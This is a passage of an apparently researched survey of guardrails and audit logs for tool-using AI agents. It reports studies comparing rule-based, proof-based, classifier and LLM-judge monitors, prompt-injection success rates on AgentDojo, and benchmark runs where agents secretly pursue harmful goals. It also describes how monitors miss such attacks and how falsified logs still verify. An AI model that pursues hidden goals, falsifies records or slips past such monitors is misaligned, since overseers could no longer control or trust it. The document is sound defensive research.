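Copies of the fingerprint don't help if the software writes a false entry to begin with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify its own record. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

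They also found such gaps in software that nobody had tampered with. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, records from 19 of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, and an auditor reading any of these records would see nothing wrong.

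Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 records and asked three language models to spot the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging each copy by a majority vote of three people, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

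Comparing two independently written records worked much better. The researchers kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where messages pass to and from the model. They then checked each log for entries missing from the other, which revealed both omissions and fabrications in the harness's log. On records from a model they hadn't used while developing the method, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

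The integrity levels of Nian and colleagues don't capture this difference. A level 3 record with a valid signature may still be false or incomplete, so a report on a guardrail should state who wrote each record and how well it is protected.

### Recording decisions while the system fails

A record is most likely to lose entries during a crash or an outage. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of a guardrail that allows a $450 refund. The agent pays it, and the database crashes before saving the decision. After the restart, the chain is missing that entry but still verifies, and nothing shows who authorised the payment.

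Shaw built and tested Oathpost, a rule-based guardrail designed to prevent this. It saves each decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error instead of an answer, and an agent configured to fail closed then doesn't make the call. The test checked five properties:

- Every decision that a client receives has exactly one matching record.
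- No request has two decision records.
- No decision record lacks a request.
- The chain verifies.
- An agent that must fail closed acts only after a recorded approval, and an agent allowed to continue during an outage leaves at least a note that it acted unchecked.

The chain can't reveal missing entries, so the test software kept a separate list of every request and answer on the client's side and compared it with the chain afterwards. Shaw caused 13 types of fault, including crashing, freezing and slowing the database, cutting the network, filling the disk and killing the guardrail. Shaw tested each type in five runs and did five more without a fault, for a total of 70 runs. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second, with the fault usually active for 20 seconds.

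The clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals. The other 1,668 requests got no answer. Every decision that a client received was recorded in the chains, every record matched a request, no request had two records, and all 70 chains passed verification.

To check that the test could detect lost decisions, Shaw also ran a deliberately weakened version five times, in which the database confirmed each entry before it had reached the disk. Crashing the database then destroyed seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, so only the comparison with the clients' list exposed the losses.

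The main test found no losses in 155,946 requests, but this is weaker statistical evidence than the number of requests might suggest, because a loss can occur only in the moments around a fault. Each type of fault had five runs, and five crashes without a loss are compatible with losses in up to 45% of crashes (1 − 0.05^(1/5)). The design gives a better reason for confidence, since the guardrail doesn't create an answer until the database has confirmed the entry. Shaw built both the guardrail and the test, ran everything on one laptop, and didn't test a power cut or a dishonest operator.

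The faults did create records of decisions that clients never used. The chain held decisions for 287 requests that got no answer and one that got an error. Another 4,548 decisions (3.6% of the total) arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's client software would already have given up. An entry marked "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the refund took place, so the shop would have to compare the chain with the payment company's list.

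In another 17,810 calls made through that client software, no agent configured to fail closed acted without a recorded approval. But by default, Oathpost lets an agent continue when the guardrail doesn't respond, so an operator has to change that setting to get this protection.

### What a durable record costs

At low load, saving the record took 12.9 of the 28.6 milliseconds the server spent on each decision, or about 45%. Over five repetitions, one customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. At 20 checks per task, the median rate is enough for about 10,500 tasks an hour, far more than our shop needs.

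The limit exists because each entry needs the fingerprint of the previous one, so an organisation's entries must be written one at a time. Four organisations with separate chains together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one. Writing to disk accounted for about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds by which each entry delayed the next. Messages between the guardrail and the database took much of the rest, so throughput depends heavily on the distance between them. When Shaw added 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, the guardrail delivered about one decision a second.

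*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured the difference between buffered and durable records. The software hands a buffered record to the operating system without waiting for the disk, but it waits until a durable record is saved. The test used a simple fixed policy on one computer.

| Record | Requests per second | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy check only | 1,717,597 | 0.0009 ms |
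| Buffered | 27,193 | 0.14 ms |
| Durable | about 242 | 16 ms |

Durable records cut requests per second by a factor of about 112. A million decisions would take 37 seconds with buffered records and 69 minutes with durable ones. Much of the 16-millisecond delay came from four threads waiting to write to the same log. With one thread, the delay was about 4 milliseconds and the number of requests per second was almost the same. Beshane's 242 and Shaw's 58.5 aren't comparable, because Beshane timed only the policy check and the record, while Shaw timed a complete service with a separate database.

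Buffered records may be good enough for a chatbot filter, where losing a few entries in a crash does little harm. For refunds, durable records are worth the extra milliseconds. Operators could also choose by action, using durable records for payments and buffered ones for order lookups.

With each decision, Beshane's system returns a signed receipt that states whether the record is durable. The receipt also identifies the request and the record's place in the sequence, so a client who keeps it can later demand the matching record. The record includes a fingerprint of the exact policy text. If a client resends a request, the system returns the original decision instead of creating a second record. But the signature proves only that someone with the key signed the receipt. As Beshane says, it doesn't prove that the policy or a model ran correctly.

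### What each design can log and replay

An auditor can test a recorded decision by replaying it, which means running the guardrail again on the same input and comparing the results. What a guardrail must record for replay to work depends on its design.

| Design | What to record | What a replay can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based guardrail | Policy version, matching rule, the call's arguments and any history the rule used | The same decision, and the rule that produced it |
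| Proof-based enforcement | Policy version, the checker and its proof, the input facts and the history | The same decision, and that it follows from the formal policy |
| Classifier-based filter | Model version, exact text, score and threshold | The same score or one very close to it, but not the reason for it |
| LLM judge | Model version, instruction, everything the judge received, settings, verdict and stated reason | Another verdict, which may differ from the first |

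Proposed log formats include many of these fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the outcome, the matching rule, the risk score and the approval status. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the policy version and a fingerprint of the context behind the decision. Oathpost records the result of every rule. When it has to decide without some of its data, it marks the affected rules "not evaluated" instead of "passed", so an auditor won't mistake a skipped check for a successful one.

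Rules are the easiest to replay. The shop could rerun March's refund requests under a corrected limit of "$500 or less" and list every decision that changed. Proof-based enforcement allows the same, and with the proof, the auditor doesn't need to check that the program applied the formal policy correctly. But a replay would repeat any mistake in the input facts, so the shop should keep the confirmation screen or message each fact came from.

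An auditor can learn more from a filter's score than from a yes or no. A message that scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.70 was a borderline case, and the operator can use old scores to calculate how many messages a different threshold would have blocked. Reproducing a score requires the original model. An operator who runs an open model can keep a copy, but a hosted filter may change without notice, as Lakera Guard probably did between two runs of BELLS-O.

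LLM judges that run on hosted models have the same problem, and the same version of a judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. The log has to contain the input the judge received. A judge built to Anthropic's design doesn't get the agent's messages, so an auditor who replayed the whole conversation would be testing a decision based on different input.

Replay also conflicts with privacy, because the shop has to keep the customer's message to replay the decision. A fingerprint of the message lets an auditor confirm that a copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the message from it. A log of customers' messages, however, is an attractive target for thieves. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents and erases them after a set period, while the chain of decisions remains verifiable. After the erasure, an auditor can still establish that the guardrail allowed a refund at a certain time,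 but can't test whether it should have allowed the refund.

### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the organisation using it monitor its operation.

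The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Elsewhere, the Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months.

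High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirement for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, the requirement will apply from 2 August 2028. An agent that screened job applicants or decided who could buy on credit would probably count as high-risk, but one that only handled refunds for a shop probably would not.

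Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain, a signature or a second record from an independent writer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply when people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is an interpretation, since Article 12 doesn't specify how much detail about people's involvement most systems must log. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore log every refund automatically and still have no field for the customer's confirmation.

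## Comparing the designs on the same tasks

The results so far come from different tasks, attacks and agents, so they can't show which design to choose. Several studies from 2026 ran two or more designs on the same cases, though in most of them the researchers had built one of the systems they compared.

### Tether and an LLM judge

In November 2026, Sistla and colleagues, a team led from Google DeepMind, compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, the judge described earlier. Both are guardrails for agents that run commands on a computer. The text of a command can reveal little about its effects. For example, a line that starts a Python script doesn't show what the script will do, and running the script to find out may cause the damage.

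Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and holds back outgoing network messages. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Tether uses the system calls to infer a list of simple actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Each file has a label that records how confidential its contents are, from public to secret, and whether they come from a trusted source. In the earlier example, copying the confidential inventory into the report changes the report's label from "public" to "sensitive", so Tether blocks the second upload.

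The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate files. Sistla and colleagues wrote rules for the same example in other policy languages. Standard Cedar could not distinguish the two uploads. Dogwood needed another rule for each extra copying step and, by default, checked at most the previous 24 hours.

If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

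The policy has 24 rules. The team proved in Lean that, over any sequence of permitted actions, it has seven properties:

- Secret data never reaches the agent.
- An agent that has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data, the agent loses most of those exceptions too.
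- Secret data stays on the local network, and sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services.
- No data reaches a blocked host.
- If the operator lists the permitted outside hosts, the agent can't contact any others.

These properties apply to the actions that Tether infers, so they hold on a real computer only if the inference and the rest of the trusted base work correctly. In the team's tests, an attacking agent's success rate against Tether fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it found.

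Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its ordinary work. An open-source version of Auto Mode judged the same runs twice, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Benchmark | Guardrail | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
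|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% (199 of 199) | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto Mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% (145 of 145) | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode, default | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto Mode with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| Both | Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
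| Both | Auto Mode, default | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Both | Auto Mode with the policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Tether caught 29 harmful runs that default Auto Mode missed, and default Auto Mode caught none that Tether missed, so chance can't explain the gap in detection. But the 199 harmful runs on MonitoringBenchHonest have only four goals among them, so they provide less evidence than 199 different attacks would.

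Nearly all the judge's misses were on that benchmark. On LinuxArena, the judge with the policy missed 2 of 145 attacks and blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. At those rates, in a service with a million harmless runs and 100 harmful ones, Tether would raise about 50,000 false alarms and miss nothing. The judge would raise about 17,000 and miss one or two harmful runs, which many operators would prefer.

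Whether Tether's 74 false alarms were mistakes depends on the policy. Fifty came from changes to protected files that the task hadn't requested, for example while installing software. Another 7 came from contact with hosts the task hadn't mentioned, and 17 from reads of secret or sensitive files, for example when a broad search opened them. Sistla and colleagues consider the first two kinds correct refusals, though a user who only wanted the software installed might disagree. Counting only the other 17 as mistakes would give a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

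### How far the Tether result reaches

The 100% covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required judging content, which no formal monitor can do. An agent might add malicious code to a file it is allowed to edit. If a quarter of attacks were of this kind and Tether missed them all, it would detect at most 75% of attacks.

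The main test also left out background processes and database operations. Tether can block these outright, which would intercept another 36.3% of runs on one benchmark and 71.5% on the other. But the paper reports no false-positive rate for such a ban, and an agent that maintains a web shop could hardly work without a database.

Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy on the benchmarks' own traces. A language model proposed rules, the team replayed the traces to find rules that blocked too much or too little, and the model revised those rules. The scores therefore don't show how a policy written in advance would perform on new tasks. However, the team set each task's labels and permitted hosts without using information about the harmful goal.

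The two systems also worked from different evidence. Auto Mode had the text of each command, while Tether had the command's observed effects, so only Tether could detect an attack inside a script. The judge might have caught many of those attacks if it had received Tether's list of inferred actions, but the team didn't test that combination. The gap in detection therefore can't be credited to formal rules alone.

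### Compiled rules and an LLM verifier

*NOMOS* compares designs on live tasks, where the agent can respond to a refusal. The researchers tested its compiled rules against an LLM verifier they modelled on PolicyGuard. The verifier reads the conversation before each call that would change data. Each design guarded the same agent on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, with five attempts at each task.

| Measure | No guardrail | Compiled rules | LLM verifier |
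|---|---|---|---|
| Average task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks completed in all five attempts | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Model calls made by the guardrail | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

The difference in task success between the two guardrails isn't statistically significant, but they may still not be equally good. The true share of tasks that the verifier completes in all five attempts could be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than the rules' share to 18 points higher. The verifier's results also depended heavily on the model it used. With a model running on the researchers' own hardware, it completed only 16.0% of tasks in all five attempts, significantly fewer than the rules did.

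Preparing the rules took 40 model calls, which incurred no fees on local hardware and cost $1.02 with a hosted model. These figures exclude the initial labour of defining the conditions that rules may use, such as "the user has confirmed", and writing the code that tests each one.

The comparison covers success, time and calls, but not how many violations each guardrail stopped. *NOMOS* compares violations only with those of an unguarded agent. The rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. Part of the reduction came from the agent changing data less often: it made 116 data-changing calls instead of 353.

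Blocking forbidden calls can raise task success because a forbidden change may leave the booking database in the wrong state, which fails the task, while an agent whose call is refused can still find a permitted solution. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a related study of fixed checks for agents, concludes that these checks help only when the system's state is enough to decide whether a call breaks the policy, the tool would otherwise accept the forbidden call, and the tasks include situations where the agent might make it.

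In retail, the rules barely changed the average success rate, which was 52.4% without them and 50.2% with them. However, 52 of the 239 successful unguarded runs broke the policy, compared with 11 of the 229 successful runs with the rules. The rate of success without a violation therefore rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. This gain assumes that the policy requires a fresh "yes" for every change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the gain shrinks to less than one percentage point.

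The researchers also ran several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same agent and attacks throughout.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking text from tools as data | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, with rules generated for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
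| Rules compiled from a written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The agent attempted the attacker's payment or password change in 122 of the 288 attacked runs with compiled rules, and the guardrail blocked it every time, so the zero result is due to the guardrail. That result excludes eight runs in which the agent redirected an injected payment to someone already in the user's payment history, which the rules allowed.

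AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one and revised it after looking at ordinary banking runs. Their rules suit some kinds of work far better than others. In the Slack setting, they cut completion of ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often involve messaging a person or opening a link that the agent found in something it read, and the rules treat these people and links the same way as ones supplied by an attacker.

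### A comparison with nothing to stop

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared a small classifier with an LLM judge, using AgentDojo's tools in an agent harness called Hermes. Both guards had the same policy, tasks, attacks and fixed limits on what the agent could do. A third condition used no guard, and a fourth used the fixed limits alone. Each condition had 64 ordinary tasks and 64 attacked ones.

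Jev-Guard spent an average of 1.33 seconds reviewing each ordinary task, while the judge spent 4.80. The agent completed 51 ordinary tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with the judge. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance, though Jev-Guard also stopped 25 proposed actions in those tasks and the judge stopped 3. In practice, some of those 25 actions might only have been delayed, because Jev-Guard can ask the user for approval and the automated test counted every such request as a refusal.

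No violations occurred with either guard, but none occurred without a guard either, so Hu and colleagues don't credit either guard with preventing any. Without the unguarded arm, both guards would have appeared to offer perfect protection. Hu and colleagues could check only 48 of the 64 attacked tasks for partial violations, and finding none in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%.

### Why false-positive rates have to match

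*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of systems on 535 requests designed to make an agent break a policy and 535 harmless ones. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, such as making a transfer above a $500 limit, so a guard couldn't succeed just by recognising banned tools.

| System | Violating requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
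|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy in its own instructions | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Small model by Wen and colleagues | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6-luna as judge | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard trained by Shang and colleagues | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 let through fewer violations than GPT-6-luna and refused fewer harmless requests. The trained guard let through 2.25 percentage points fewer violations than Claude Haiku 4.5 but refused 2.25 points more harmless requests. Shang and colleagues note that they didn't match the systems to refuse the same share of harmless requests, and either of these two might be better if they had.

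The researchers' own guard shows how much the definition of a block can matter. It gives one of five responses, from "pass" to "block". One training method seemed better than another because its guard blocked 15 attacks that the other guard did not. The other guard had answered "verify" to 13 of them, which the test didn't count as a block. When the researchers counted "verify" as a block too, the advantage disappeared.

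The unguarded agent carried out a forbidden call in 98.5% of the violating cases when its instructions left out the policy, and in 14.8% when they included it. The guards in the table checked calls from the agent without the policy, so the results don't show how much the guards would help an agent that had it.

Shang and colleagues also didn't compare trained guards with complete rule checks, although they wrote such checks to help label the data. For a fixed $500 limit, a check that compares the amount with the limit would probably outperform every model in the table.

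### A protocol for the shop

The shop should begin with one written policy and keep it fixed throughout the test. People who didn't build any of the guardrails should use it to label every test case before the runs start. This would settle, for example, whether refusing an unrequested change counts as a false alarm. Each team can tune its guardrail on practice tasks but shouldn't have access to the test tasks.

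Every arm should then handle the same live refund conversations with the same agent, several times each. The simulated customers must be able to confirm an amount, correct a mistake or change their minds, because much of the refund policy concerns consent. One arm should have no guardrail, only the policy in the agent's instructions, which the shop would include anyway. Another should use only simple rules, to test whether the more elaborate designs improve on them.

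The designs should also receive the same facts, or the report should state where those facts differ. Ravindran and Deochake note that the language model in their test worked from prepared facts and explicit guidance instead of raw code. The shop could test its judge twice, once on the conversation alone and once with the order record and confirmed amount added.

To match false-positive rates, testers can start with the rules, which have no threshold to adjust. If the rules flag 2% of harmless refund calls in practice, testers set the filter's threshold and the judge's instructions to flag about 2% as well, then remeasure the rates on the test tasks. With 1,000 harmless calls, 20 false alarms are compatible with a true rate of 1.3% to 3.1%, so an exact match isn't possible. If one guardrail can't get close to 2%, testers should report its two rates without ranking it, unless it is better or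 worse on both.

Attackers should get the same time, money and number of attempts against each arm, and be free to study each one and adapt, because an attack written to mislead the judge is a weak test of the rules. If almost all attacks fail against the unguarded agent, the testers can feed wrongful refund calls straight to each guardrail to measure its detection rate separately.

Cases outside a guardrail's scope, such as store credits that the agent grants through a script, should count toward the total and also appear on a separate line.

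After the ordinary runs, the testers carry out an outage test and an audit. In the outage test, they switch off the guardrail while refunds are in progress and count the wrongful refunds paid and the legitimate ones refused. In the audit, someone who didn't watch the runs uses only the logs to classify each refund in a sample as compliant with the policy, in violation of it or impossible to judge. The testers then compare these verdicts with their own record.

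The shop could record the results on a scorecard like this one:

| Measure | No guardrail | Rules only | Filter | LLM judge | Proof-based | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless refund calls flagged (target 2%) | | | | | | |
| Wrongful refund calls detected | | | | | | |
| Attacks that succeeded, of all attempted | | | | | | |
| Attacks outside the guardrail's scope | | | | | | |
| Attempts and money spent on attacks | | | | | | |
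| Policy clauses checked, of ten | | | | | | |
| Legitimate tasks completed | | | | | | |
| Legitimate tasks completed without a violation | | | | | | |
| Added delay: median and slowest 1% | | | | | | |
| Fees per thousand checks | | | | | | |
| Staff hours to set up and maintain | | | | | | |
| Outage: wrongful refunds paid | | | | | | |
| Outage: legitimate refunds refused | | | | | | |
| Sampled refunds the auditor judged correctly | | | | | | |

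The "no guardrail" column will have a few gaps, such as the detection rate. The shop should decide beforehand which rows matter most and set minimums for them, so that it doesn't choose its priorities to suit the winner.

### What a second guardrail adds

The last column is for a combination of guardrails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the case for defence in depth, in which several protections, each meant to be sufficient alone, make a complete failure much less likely. Suppose one guardrail detects 90% of attacks, another detects 80%, and the shop refuses a refund if either objects. If they fail independently, an attack gets past both only 2% of the time:

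$$1-(1-0.90)(1-0.80)=0.98$$

Their false alarms also add up. If they wrongly flag 2% and 5% of harmless calls, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.05)=0.069$$

so the shop detects 98% of attacks but refuses 6.9% of harmless calls. It could instead refuse only when both object, which would reduce false alarms to 0.1% but detection to 72%.

Two guardrails that miss the same attacks add less protection. The correlation between their misses, φ, is 0 if they fail independently and rises as they fail together. If the guardrails miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

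$$m_1m_2+\varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

For the shop, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.3 would lower combined detection from 98% to 94.4%, and a correlation of 0.646 would lower it to about 90%, hardly better than the first guardrail alone.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured that second value for two detectors that read the same model's internal features at different depths. The researchers chose a pair that was likely to fail together, because they had trained both detectors on the same data. The correlation fell to 0.268 after they adjusted for each request's difficulty, so much of the overlap came from requests that were hard for every safeguard. Those requests would still get past both detectors.

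LLM judges from different vendors may still fail on the same tasks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested combinations of fixed rules and LLM judges for agents and found that the judges' failures were correlated, even though each pair came from different vendors.

Guardrails that examine different things can together catch more attacks than guardrails that miss attacks independently. Suppose 60% of attacks involved wrong amounts, and a rule caught all of those while a judge caught all the others. Together they would catch every attack, whereas independent guardrails with the same detection rates would catch 76%. In *AgentTrust* (2026), fixed rules classified 48.1% of cases correctly on a set of attacks that mostly depended on meaning, while four LLM judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. On another set of 630 actions, where the rules were strong, adding a judge that could overrule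 them only when it was confident cut missed attacks from 6.1% to 0.9%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 2.1%.

Sending only unclear cases to the judge can also save money. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) first checks where each argument in a tool call came from, then uses a list of known values, and finally a judge. The paper tests two versions of the first check on the same recorded runs.

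| First check | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed | Decisions that reached the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% | 3.1% |
| Hand-written detectors | 95.3% | 89.3% | 31.0% |

The better first check needed a tenth as many judge decisions and blocked fewer harmless runs. But calls that the first check allows never reach the later layers, so the judge can't catch what the first check misses. The formula for two guardrails that can each refuse any call therefore doesn't apply here.

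Testers can measure what a layer contributes by removing it and running the same tasks again. If the shop's judge detects 160 of 200 attacks but the rules already stop 156 of those, the judge adds four detections. The shop can then weigh those four against the judge's fees, the delay it adds and the honest customers it turns away.
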